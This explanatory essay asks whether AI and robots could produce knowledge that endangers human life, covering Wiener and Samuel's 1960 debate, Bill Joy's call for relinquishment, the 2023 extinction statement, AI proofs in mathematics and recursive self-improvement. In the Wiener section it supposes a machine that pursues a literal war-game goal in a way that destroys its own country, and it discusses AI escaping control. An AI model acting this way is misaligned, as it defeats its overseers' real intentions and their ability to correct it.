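# Could AI and Robots Create Knowledge That Endangers Human Life?

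## What is the worry, and who has raised it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build machines that do things that require intelligence when people do them. For about as long as the field has existed, some scientists have worried that such machines will gain knowledge that people lack, and that this knowledge will harm or displace people. The most serious worry is human extinction. Someone can hold this worry without thinking extinction is likely, if they think it is possible and the stakes are too high to wait for certainty.

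The "alternative forms of knowledge" that would come from machines are of three kinds, and each would cause harm in a different way.

People would be unable to follow some of the results that AI and robots produce. Suppose a program reports tumours from scans of patients' lungs and is repeatedly right, but no doctor can work out which features of the scans indicate a tumour. The hospital can then use this knowledge but cannot explain it. This need not hurt anyone, but it could if people come to rely on such results and one of them is wrong.

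Others would be discoveries that people fully understand and that make mass killing easier. In Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, a molecular biologist whose family has been killed builds a contagious disease and releases it. If a machine worked out how to make such a disease, the danger would come from whoever got hold of the recipe, even if the machine had no goals and did nothing more.

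Some of this dangerous knowledge would be held by a machine that acts on it. For example, if a computer that had learned strategy from war games had the authority to launch missiles, people might not find out what it had learned about winning until it launched them.

An AI model is a program whose abilities come from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, computer code or laboratory equipment. A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts physically, whether or not an AI model directs it. This includes some welding arms in car factories but excludes chatbots. Superintelligence means an AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, "smarter than the best human brains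 in practically every field". An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's power over its own future. In the second case, people could survive and even live comfortably.

### Wiener and Samuel

Fiction writers raised the worry before scientists did. *TASRA* (2023), a survey of the ways AI could harm whole societies, traces the warning to Samuel Butler in 1863 and Karel Čapek in 1920, then to the computing pioneers Alan Turing in 1951 and Norbert Wiener in 1960. I. J. Good added in 1966 that machines able to improve themselves might become uncontrollable.

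Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. Some of his early warnings were about people rather than machines. *The history of digital ethics* (2025) quotes a passage from his 1950 book *The Human Use of Human Beings* in which he calls the machines "helpless by themselves" and warns that some group may use them to control everyone else.

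Ten years later, he no longer thought machines were so helpless. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputed an assumption he thought most people held, that a machine can produce only what someone put into it and that people can therefore always step in and correct it. Judging by the article, he changed his mind because machines had begun to learn.

His main example was a program at IBM that played checkers (draughts). To choose a move, a simple checkers program scores each legal move on a few features, such as number of pieces, mobility and command of the board. It multiplies each score by a weight, adds up the results and plays the move with the highest total. If the weights never changed, the program would always play the same way, and an opponent who found a weakness could exploit it every time. The learning program also kept a record of its games.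 Now and then it stopped playing and searched the record for the weights that best distinguished wins from losses. *God and Golem, Inc* (preface dated 1963) gives an example in which the weights for command, mobility and number of pieces might change from 9:4:4 to 10:3:2. After ten to twenty hours of training, the program could beat the man who had written it.

So the machine had produced something that nobody had knowingly put into it. Whether people could still intervene was a separate question. Wiener conceded that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build. But the machine works faster than they do, so they may not understand it until long after the task is over. By the time a driver reacts, the car may already have hit the wall. An off switch does not solve this, because the operator may not learn in time that they need to use it. Wiener compared the operator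 to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work well but who cannot stand up because the muscles send no signal about the position of the body.

Speed would matter less if the machine were sure to pursue what its owner wanted. Wiener expected it to carry out its instructions literally, like the charm in W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident. The problem is acute for the missile computer because nobody can train it on real nuclear wars, since enough of them to learn from would probably leave no one alive. It would have to learn from war games, and if the rules for winning the game differ from what the country actually wants, the machine may score a win in a way that destroys the country. Wiener therefore advised people to check, before starting a machine that nobody can stop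 in time, that the goal they have given it is "the purpose which we really desire".

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, replied in the same journal that September. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that it has no will and that, except for an occasional malfunction, it outputs nothing that was not put into it. Its apparent intentions are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer set. Samuel said that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion too.

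The two articles disagree less than their tone suggests. Samuel was denying that machines have wills. Wiener had partly invited this by comparing the intelligent machine to a clever Greek slave who ends up running his Roman master, and Samuel has a good point that a checkers program, unlike a slave, has no wants of its own. But the missile computer and the monkey's paw don't need wills to be dangerous, because the danger is that they do exactly what someone told them to do. The trouble would come from what Samuel calls "subsidiary intentions". On his account, a programmer who asks for victory has also asked for every step that the rules derive from victory, including steps the programmer never thought of.

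Wiener said nearly this in *God and Golem*. He granted that in one sense the designer builds in all of the machine's unexpected intelligence. But a designer who had foreseen all its habits "should have no difficulty in defeating his own creation", and for a while Samuel lost to his fairly consistently. (Wiener was fair enough to add that Samuel was no checkers expert, and that with some instruction and practice he got back on top.)

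Samuel did not change his position. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) described the field as "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Near the end of his career, in comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) wrote of an "almost paranoid obsession" with automation and judged the fears "largely unjustified", though he suspected that Wiener would have been more frightened had he foreseen how far computers would come. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* sides with Samuel on the historical record, arguing that newspapers took Wiener's prophecies as seriously as they take today's, and that his did not come true.

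That point counts against Wiener less than it seems to, because his argument was about machines that learn, and most computers of 1981 followed rules that people had written. AI models do learn, so Samuel's phrase about rules that the programmer specifies describes them badly. *Toward Ethical AIED* (2022) notes that Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, has gone back to Wiener's observations to question the field's basic assumptions. He may have done so because AI models learn.

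### Bill Joy and the case for giving up research

Wiener worried about what a machine would do with its orders, and forty years later Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, worried about what people could do with knowledge. In his *Wired* essay *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) dates the start of his unease to a 1998 conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to merge with robots. Kurzweil's book contained a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who had killed three people with his bombs. The passage described how humanity might drift into such dependence on machines that switching them off would be suicidal. Joy saw some merit in the reasoning but found this hard to admit because of who wrote it.

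Joy's main argument in the essay is that three newer technologies would lack the barriers that made the great weapons of the twentieth century hard to make. A nuclear bomb required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons tended to require large programmes. He thought genetic engineering, robotics, and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) would not require large facilities or rare materials, so individuals and small groups could misuse them. "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them," Joy wrote, and he coined the term "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

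On this account, the knowledge is so destructive because its products can copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, an engineered germ spreads from person to person. In genetics, Joy particularly feared a disease like the one in Herbert's novel. In nanotechnology, he feared "gray goo", a swarm of tiny devices that multiply without limit and destroy the living world, possibly after a mere laboratory accident. In robotics, he feared a machine that builds improved copies of itself until they amount to a rival species. He thought an intelligent robot might be possible by 2030.

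Joy then considered ways to avoid the danger. Fleeing into space would leave most people behind, and the danger might well follow those who left. The nanotechnologist Eric Drexler had proposed a defensive shield that would act as a kind of immune system for the whole biosphere, but Joy replied that immune systems sometimes attack the body they protect. Waiting would not help, because companies had strong commercial reasons to press on, and ideas, unlike uranium, can be copied freely once they are public. The remaining option was what Joy called relinquishment, which meant stopping development of the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". The United States had set a precedent by unilaterally giving up biological weapons, partly because others could easily duplicate such weapons once someone had done the hard work of creating them. International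 treaties against biological and chemical weapons followed. Joy admitted that policing commercial research would be much harder than policing weapons laboratories, and would require intrusive inspection and scientists willing to blow the whistle on their colleagues.

The argument fits some of the three technologies better than others. A virus copies itself inside whoever catches it, so "knowledge alone" is at least roughly what an attacker lacks. A robot that copies itself needs metal, motors and computer chips, which somebody has to supply. Nanotechnology has so far fallen short of what both its admirers and its critics expected. Joy thought the breakthrough to molecular "assemblers", the machines behind the gray goo scenario, was quite likely within twenty years, but those years passed without one.

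People make most of the dangerous discoveries in the essay, but it is still relevant to AI. If a lack of knowledge is all that prevents a catastrophe, a machine that easily produces knowledge removes that obstacle.

Within weeks, John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, published *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000). They accused Joy of tunnel vision, of watching the technology and leaving out the people around it. They recalled that futurists in the 1950s expected a small nuclear power plant in every home, but protesters, regulators, worried scientists and the neighbours of Three Mile Island and Chernobyl greatly slowed nuclear power's spread. Genetically modified crops had also seemed unstoppable until, within about a year, consumers boycotted them and the seed company Monsanto suspended its research on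 sterile seeds. Brown and Duguid also complained that futurists count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", treating every step after the first as trivial. They argued that a molecule that copies itself in a test tube is very far from a species of robots, and that society would have many chances to intervene along the way.

Brown and Duguid's best point is that warnings can help prevent what they predict. Thomas Malthus was sure that population growth would starve society, and H. G. Wells that technology would crush it. Brown and Duguid argued that both men helped prevent these futures by sounding the alarm. On this view, Joy's essay also helps society adapt, which is part of the reason its gloomy forecast will turn out to be wrong.

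How reassuring this is depends on the kind of danger. Reactors lost public support after visible accidents that nearly everyone survived. A society can learn from a series of limited accidents, but it may have no chance to learn from a plague that spreads round the world in a month. The forces that held back nuclear power also did much less to hold back nuclear weapons, which are closer to what Joy had in mind. Brown and Duguid thought robots were no great threat because they could not learn "in any significant way", and judged computer science about as far as ever from the language skills of a five-year-old. That part of their reply is out of date, because AI models can now learn and use language.

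### Caution, and the statement of 2023

Joy's grandmother, who had worked as a nurse since before the First World War, believed that nobody should take antibiotics without real need, though she had no studies to cite. Overuse later bred resistant and more dangerous bacteria, and Joy concluded that common sense is often right "in advance of the scientific evidence".

A "cautious" scientist here means one who thinks that a severe enough possible harm warrants restraint before anyone has proved the danger. Policy makers call this the precautionary principle. A cautious scientist may think a catastrophe improbable and still want to slow down. Wiener was cautious in this way. He did not call for an end to research, but he rejected the "naive assumption" that the faster people rush to use new powers, the better.

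There is a decent reason not to wait for proof. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on international law, says that much of the risk from AI lies in people's inability to predict what the risk is. Wiener had made a similar point about "failsafe" devices, which ensure that a machine breaks down harmlessly, as when a pump empties itself instead of exploding. They work against dangers that the engineer has already recognised, but the worst dangers "do not bear a label on their face". This reasoning has no obvious limit, however, because one can imagine an unlabelled danger behind almost any research. Restraint can also harm people, including the patients whom genetic engineering might cure, as Joy acknowledged. Anyone arguing for caution therefore needs some account of how the harm would come about, since the argument would otherwise rule out almost all research.

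The best-known warning about AI is the *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, released on 30 May 2023. Its single sentence calls for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but doesn't explain how AI could cause extinction. The organisers kept it short to open up discussion and to let experts who took the danger seriously see how many others did.

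More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the statement when The New York Times published *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists Stuart Russell, Peter Norvig, professors from Chinese universities, and scholars of pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. The organisers confirmed each name by email or personal contact. None of Meta's leaders signed, and The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that Yann LeCun, then the company's chief AI scientist, was absent.

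Given these names, it is hard to dismiss the worry as one held only by people who do not understand the machines. But the signatures do not show that the worry is correct, and we cannot tell from the list how many experts read the sentence and declined to sign. The sentence is also easy to agree on. Someone who fears an engineered plague and someone who fears a machine that pursues the wrong purpose can both sign it, though they may have little else in common and would want quite different precautions.

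## Can machines create knowledge of their own?

Samuel's checkers program learned to beat him using weights that nobody had given it, but Samuel had chosen the features to weigh, and everyone knew the rules of the game. The fears described so far could come true only if machines can discover things about mathematics, nature or technology that no person knows. In 2026 machines did this repeatedly in mathematics, but there is less evidence that they have done so in other fields.

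AI discovery is mostly trial and error. A program proposes a candidate, such as a step in a proof, a piece of code or a mixture of chemicals. It tests the candidate with a checker or an experiment, keeps whatever passes or comes closest, and uses that to make its next proposals. This loop can run without an AI model. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the Princeton mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) points out that a simple program could go through all possible proofs in order and eventually reach any proof that exists, though usually far too slowly to be useful. A model that has learned from existing mathematics makes much better guesses, and it can drop an approach that is failing.

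The loop works best when results are quick to check. Wang (2026) wrote an ordinary search program, with no AI model, to study how matrices, or tables of numbers, are multiplied. The program proved that multiplying two 3-by-3 matrices takes at least 20 multiplications in an arithmetic whose only numbers are 0 and 1. The previous lower bound, 19, dated from 2003. The search took an hour and a half on a laptop, but verifying the finished proof took seconds.

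When answers are so easy to check, a program can try a million wrong ones before finding one that works. Developers can also train a model by automatically rewarding it whenever its answer passes the check. This technique, called reinforcement learning, has driven the recent gains in coding and mathematics, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. It is harder to apply where success is vaguely defined or slow to confirm, as when a scientist chooses a new line of research.

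An easy check doesn't help if it tests for the wrong thing, because the loop will then find something useless that passes. Mathematicians have an unusually good check in machine-checked proofs, which are written so that a computer can verify every step, usually in a programming language called Lean. People still have to confirm that the theorem as stated in Lean means what they intended, but that is far less work than reading a hundred pages of argument.

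### Two results in mathematics

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids, and engineers and weather forecasters rely on them. The equations treat a fluid as continuous, ignoring its molecules. For about ninety years, mathematicians did not know whether the equations allowed a fluid that starts out flowing smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offered a million dollars for the answer.

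On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. The solution is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches, speeding up as it shrinks, while a smooth outside force acts on the fluid and its total energy stays finite. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked at the same time, running code, reading a stored copy of the internet and sending one another messages. They had a proof about 88 hours after the first agents started, and a second AI model took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and verify it. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages on this problem alone. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimated the cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of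 Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

People did steer the work. OpenAI's researchers assigned some groups of agents to prove that fluids always stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. They also set easier problems. Nearly 100 agents solved one of these, on fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. The researchers then moved agents over from other Millennium problems and showed them the solution. Later they used Codex, the company's coding tool, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others. According to OpenAI, those later prompts drew on what the agents themselves had found.

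The agents also started from a human idea. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain, had worked out how to stack an endless series of well-behaved flows so that the combined flow blows up. But the force needed to drive the combined flow was rough. The prize problem requires a smooth force, which the agents still had to find. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that the two Spaniards were the heroes of the story.

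Credit for that last step is in dispute. Twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released proofs of several closely related results, which they had reached with AI models, including OpenAI's. OpenAI had started its own effort after hearing a rumour about their work. Buckmaster appears to suggest in his statement that the company's researchers or agents may have benefited from what the pair had typed into its tools. OpenAI denied that any person or agent saw the work before the pair released it, but said it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models.

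This matters a lot to the people involved, but it has less bearing on whether machines can discover things. Buckmaster and Alpöge's proofs also came largely from AI models, and none of their released results covered the full Navier–Stokes equations. Even if OpenAI's model had learned something from their drafts, it still had to find a proof that nobody else had.

The other result concerns matrix multiplication. The method taught in schools uses about n³ multiplications to multiply two n-by-n matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of the usual eight. His method extends to large matrices, because a large matrix can be divided into four blocks and treated as a 2-by-2 matrix of blocks. Dividing each block in the same way compounds the saving and reduces the total to about n^2.81. The smallest power that any method can approach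 is called the exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω. It can't be below 2, since the answer has n² entries, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2. Decades of refinements had lowered the best known upper bound to about 2.371.

OpenAI's AI-generated proofs brought it below 2.258 in late September 2026 and to 9/4, or 2.25, on 2 October. The October proof established that such methods exist without writing one down. By the end of the month, the computer scientist Rafael Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, had constructed one. He generalised a trick from OpenAI's proof that packs several polynomials together so that c multiplications yield c + 2 products. The packed polynomials are slightly longer than the originals, which costs something. When Pass weighed the saving against the cost, he could reach any exponent above

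(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) ÷ log(1 + 2/c).

With c = 10 this is about 2.367, a little better than the old record. With c = 100 it is about 2.261, and as c grows it approaches 3/2 × 3/2 = 9/4. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gives another explicit method. None of these results will make computers run faster. Pass calls his algorithm "galactic", meaning that its fixed overhead is so large that it would save time only on extraordinarily large matrices.

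On 24 November OpenAI released the other half, a proof that no method can beat 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains the argument, which is by contradiction. If some method did beat 9/4, one could use it to repeatedly compress a type of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. A separate proof shows that these networks cannot shrink below a certain size, so no such method can exist. OpenAI formalized the value of the exponent in Lean. In early December the auditing site Go Check Yourself rebuilt 592 modules of the code from scratch and ran them through two independent checking programs (*GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge*, 2026).

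This second result is in some ways stronger evidence that machines can create knowledge, because most experts had the wrong answer. A machine that confirms what experts already believe may only be filling in details.

### When the check is an experiment

A model can propose a law of physics or a drug in seconds, but outside mathematics and software, somebody usually has to test the proposal in the physical world. Theoretical physics is a partial exception, because mathematics can settle some of its questions. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 proposed a formula for an interaction between gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Many physicists had expected that this interaction could not occur. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) reports that another OpenAI model then proved the formula and the human authors verified it.

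In chemistry and biology, researchers have begun to connect AI to robots. Software chooses an experiment, robotic equipment carries it out, instruments measure the result, and the software uses the measurement to choose the next one. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026), a survey of AI in science, calls these systems "hybrid", and many people call them self-driving laboratories.

*A mobile robotic chemist* (2020), by Benjamin Burger and colleagues at the University of Liverpool, describes an early example of a robot running experiments. The team wanted a better photocatalyst, a material that uses light to drive a chemical reaction, to make hydrogen from water. A wheeled robot with a single arm carried samples around an ordinary laboratory between the machines that weighed, mixed, lit and measured them. A search algorithm varied ten quantities in the recipe. In eight days the robot performed 688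 experiments and found mixtures about six times as active as those it started with.

That is a real discovery, but people had picked the ingredients, and the algorithm included no knowledge of chemistry. Newer agents can read the literature and suggest their own hypotheses, which broadens the loop, but it is still slow compared with mathematics. The Liverpool robot averaged one experiment every 17 minutes, and a computer can check an enormous number of proof steps in that time.

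### Machines that build better machines

AI research is a special case because the AI it produces could take over the research. If each AI could develop a more capable successor, knowledge might grow quickly with little further help from people, a process called recursive self-improvement. The mathematician I. J. Good set out the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (dated 1965 by some authors and 1966 by others). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and these could design better ones still. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it stayed under their control.

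The logic is fine as far as it goes, but it leaves out how hard each improvement would be. If every generation finds the next one much harder to design, the process could slow to a crawl even though each machine is better than the last. One can make the point precisely with a model that the economist Charles Jones developed in the 1990s to describe research by people. Let A be the level of AI technology and S the amount of research effort. Then

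growth rate of A = k × S^λ ÷ A^β,

where k is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) is below 1 if researchers get in one another's way or duplicate work, so that doubling their number less than doubles progress. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the technology advances.

If AI does the research and doubling A doubles the effective research effort S, the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). As A increases, growth therefore speeds up if λ/β is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

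If λ = 0.6, doubling the effort multiplies progress by about 1.52. If β = 0.5, the same doubling of A makes ideas harder to find and multiplies progress by about 0.71. The product of these factors is about 1.07, so growth speeds up by 7% with each doubling of A. If the first doubling takes a year, the next takes about eleven months, and after ten doublings growth is twice as fast as at the start. Under the equation, A becomes infinite after about fifteen years. That cannot happen, so a limit the equation ignores, such as the supply of chips or electricity, would have to slow growth first.

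If β = 0.75 instead, the two effects come to 0.90. Each doubling then takes longer than the one before, and after ten doublings growth is about a third as fast as at the start. A modest change in β, which nobody knows precisely, is therefore enough to turn an explosion into a slowdown.

So far, researchers can measure how much AI already helps to improve AI models. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, sent staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's index of AI capability had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. When METR included models from all developers, the estimated speed-up fell from 1.9 times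 to 1.4.

A speed-up of this kind doesn't show whether λ/β is above 1, because AI that joins in the research will raise the pace at first either way. The ratio determines whether the pace then keeps rising. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz stresses that METR saw no strong diminishing returns and no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. That is some evidence for the explosive case, but outsiders cannot check it well. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential material, removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

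METR also measures what AI models can do unaided. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes in 50% of attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In March 2025 the best time horizon was about an hour, and METR's original chart showed it doubling every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated the chart, adding tasks that take people far longer and some that are more open-ended. According to Newsroom America, some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

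The models did worse when the task called for judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked them to design new tests for AI, which is part of its staff's job, and that the staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different skills. A long task with a checkable answer may be hard, but somebody has already decided what counts as success. Inventing a new way to train AI models requires deciding which of many vague ideas is worth an expensive trial. An AI that is excellent at checkable tasks but poor at choosing among vague ideas can still make human researchers much faster, which is roughly what METR found at Anthropic. Good's argument, however, depends on an AI that can do both.

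Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Fifteen drew the same distinction between having ideas and carrying them out, and often expected ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought that generating ideas is easy and that the difficulty would be telling good ones from bad. Eleven mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data.

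Twenty of the 25 nevertheless named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement. Those at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers said they had seen sceptical arguments fail repeatedly. Sceptics replied that people who already believe in automated research choose to work at these companies, and that the companies also want to impress investors. Both points are probably right, so asking which group knows more can't settle the matter.

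The interviews cannot show what AI researchers in general think. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, most of whom did not take part, and found ten of the 25 participants through personal contacts and recommendations. The participants also answered a year before the Navier–Stokes result, which is a long time in this field.

### Klainerman and Kelly

Klainerman published his essay in October 2026, after the Navier–Stokes result and the first half of the 9/4 result. He accepts that AI can prove hard theorems, but thinks theorems are the lesser part of mathematics. His example is the equation of degree five. Niels Abel proved that no general formula of the usual kind solves it. Évariste Galois then explained why through the symmetries of the solutions, creating a theory that changed all of algebra. Hardly anyone now reads Abel's proof. According to Klainerman, AI is good at what Abel did,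 because people have already stated the problem and developed the concepts. He sees no evidence that AI can do what Galois did, and asks what measure of error a machine could have minimised to discover calculus or quantum mechanics.

He is unimpressed by the Navier–Stokes proof in particular. He says that the flows it constructs are "highly unphysical" and probably unstable, and that the proof adds little to our understanding of real fluids.

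In November, after Klainerman wrote, Alpöge used Anthropic's Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. That month Alpöge and Buckmaster also released a heavily AI-assisted proof that a fluid can form a singularity with no outside force, which the mathematician Terence Tao discussed in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026). These are greater feats than the ones Klainerman considered, but they don't answer his argument, since people had posed both problems long before.

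The lower bound on matrix multiplication is harder for Klainerman to set aside. To prove it, OpenAI's system gave each tensor (a generalisation of a matrix) a number that behaves like a distance, which turned a question about counting operations into one about geometry. In the critical case the distances form a tripod with three equal arms, and the ratio 9/4 follows from that shape. Maier describes the construction as new. It looks like a concept that explains why the answer is 9/4, which is the kind of understanding Klainerman says he values. Nobody can yet know whether it will grow into a theory, as Galois's idea did. But the system developed it while working on a question that Strassen had raised decades before.

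Only the part of Klainerman's objection about choosing questions still holds, and METR's tests of judgement support him there. This is less comforting than it may sound, because someone who wants to break into a computer network or make a poison has already chosen the question.

Klainerman also doubts recursive self-improvement. He grants that AI systems have improved parts of their own machinery, including algorithms used in their training, but compares this with research on the origin of life, in which chemists can make many of a cell's components but still cannot make them sustain one another. The comparison is a fair warning against assuming that AI will come to improve itself without human help. But if AI does most of the work and people supply the judgement, an AI company can still progress faster than everyone outside it. METR's assessment, published a few weeks after Klainerman's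 essay, suggests that something like this has begun.

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made a different objection years before any of these results. In *Thinkism* (2008) and again in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), he argued that people who expect an intelligence explosion overrate thinking. In his view, no machine, however clever, can work out how ageing or nuclear fusion works just by thinking about what scientists have already published. It has to run experiments, and greater intelligence does not speed up the processes in cells, animals and reactors that those experiments measure.

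This objection barely applies to mathematics, and the 88 hours of the Navier–Stokes run show how fast knowledge can come when no experiment is needed. AI research falls in between. Its experiments run on computers, so researchers don't have to wait for cells to divide, but large experiments are slow and expensive. This is why so many of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed brought up computing power. The growth model above has no term for experiments. If experiments are the bottleneck, adding artificial researchers will mostly lengthen the wait to run them.

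Kelly's argument is strongest in biology, though even there AI has sometimes replaced a slow experiment with a quick prediction. Researchers used to work out the shapes of proteins one at a time with X-rays and electron microscopes. After Kelly's second essay, AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, learned to predict many of them accurately, but it learned from structures that people had spent decades determining in the laboratory. Where no such results exist, someone still has to do the experiments. Scientists who used AI to design new viruses that infect bacteria had to build and grow them to learn which ones worked, and most did not.

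## Can machines know things that people cannot understand?

A discovery can be new to everyone and still easy to understand. Chemists could read the Liverpool robot's best recipe as soon as the robot found it. Other machine knowledge is harder for people to acquire. They may never have thought of the idea, or nobody may have fully understood a very long proof. An AI model may give right answers for reasons nobody can state. It may even rely on a distinction for which people have no concept. There is good evidence for the first three possibilities and very little for the last.

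A machine "knows" something, as the word is used here, if it holds the information and can use it to get right answers, whether or not it is conscious. Understanding requires more. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues quote the philosopher Catherine Elgin, who describes understanding as a commitment to a linked body of information that is grounded in fact, responds to evidence and "enables nontrivial inference, argument, and perhaps action". A pupil who has memorised that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees knows a fact. If the pupil can use it to work out the total for a pentagon, that is at least the start of understanding.

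### Ideas that nobody had thought of

Researchers tend to propose ideas close to their existing work, so a good idea can go unexplored because it needs a mix of methods that no group has. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) use the title phrase for research directions that fit existing knowledge but that existing researchers are unlikely to propose.

They also built a program to find some. They began with 16,068 papers about large language models, which are AI models that process text. Software broke each paper into short statements about its methods and grouped similar statements into 273 "idea atoms", of which a typical paper combines three or four. The team then trained two small models. One scores coherence, or how much a set of atoms resembles the sets found in real papers. The other scores availability, or how close the set is to the past work of some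 group of authors. The program ranks sets by

score = (1 − β) × coherence + β × unavailability,

with both quantities in standard deviations from the average. The number β controls how far the program strays from what researchers would think of anyway. At β = 0.7, the team's usual setting, a familiar combination with a coherence of 2.5 and an unavailability of −1 scores 0.05, while a stranger one with values of 1 and 2 scores 1.7. At β = 0 the familiar one would win.

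To test the idea, the team trained the models only on papers from before 2025, ranked all 1,143,135 possible sets of three atoms, and compared the top 10,000 with the sets that appeared in papers during 2025. At β = 0, the list contained 762 of the 2,424 sets in those papers, 36 times as many as expected by chance, but only 29 of the 762 combined atoms that had never appeared together before. At β = 0.4, the list contained fewer sets overall but 40 of the unprecedented ones, about three times as many as expected by chance. At β = 0.9, it contained none at all.

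This is modest evidence. The program picks out unusual combinations somewhat better than chance, but an idea that people published within a year can't have been very far beyond their reach. In a small blind comparison, human raters gave the program's ideas the same average score as ideas chosen by Anthropic's Claude, and only a slightly higher score than ideas built from random atoms.

The program's research proposals are easy to understand because they are short and written in ordinary English. But Artiles and colleagues warn that their program cannot distinguish a combination that nobody has thought of from one that researchers avoid because it is unsafe or unethical. They therefore recommend a separate safety analysis before anyone applies the method to fields whose results could also do harm.

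Chess is a better test of whether people can learn what a machine has found. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became far stronger than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the program's internal workings for ideas that human players lacked. They then tried to teach those ideas to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

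When AlphaZero considers a position, its network produces thousands of numbers. Schut and colleagues treated a concept as a weighted sum of these numbers. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines that it had considered, and looked for the simplest weighted sum that was higher all along the preferred line. In symbols, they made the total size of the weights v as small as possible while requiring

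v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

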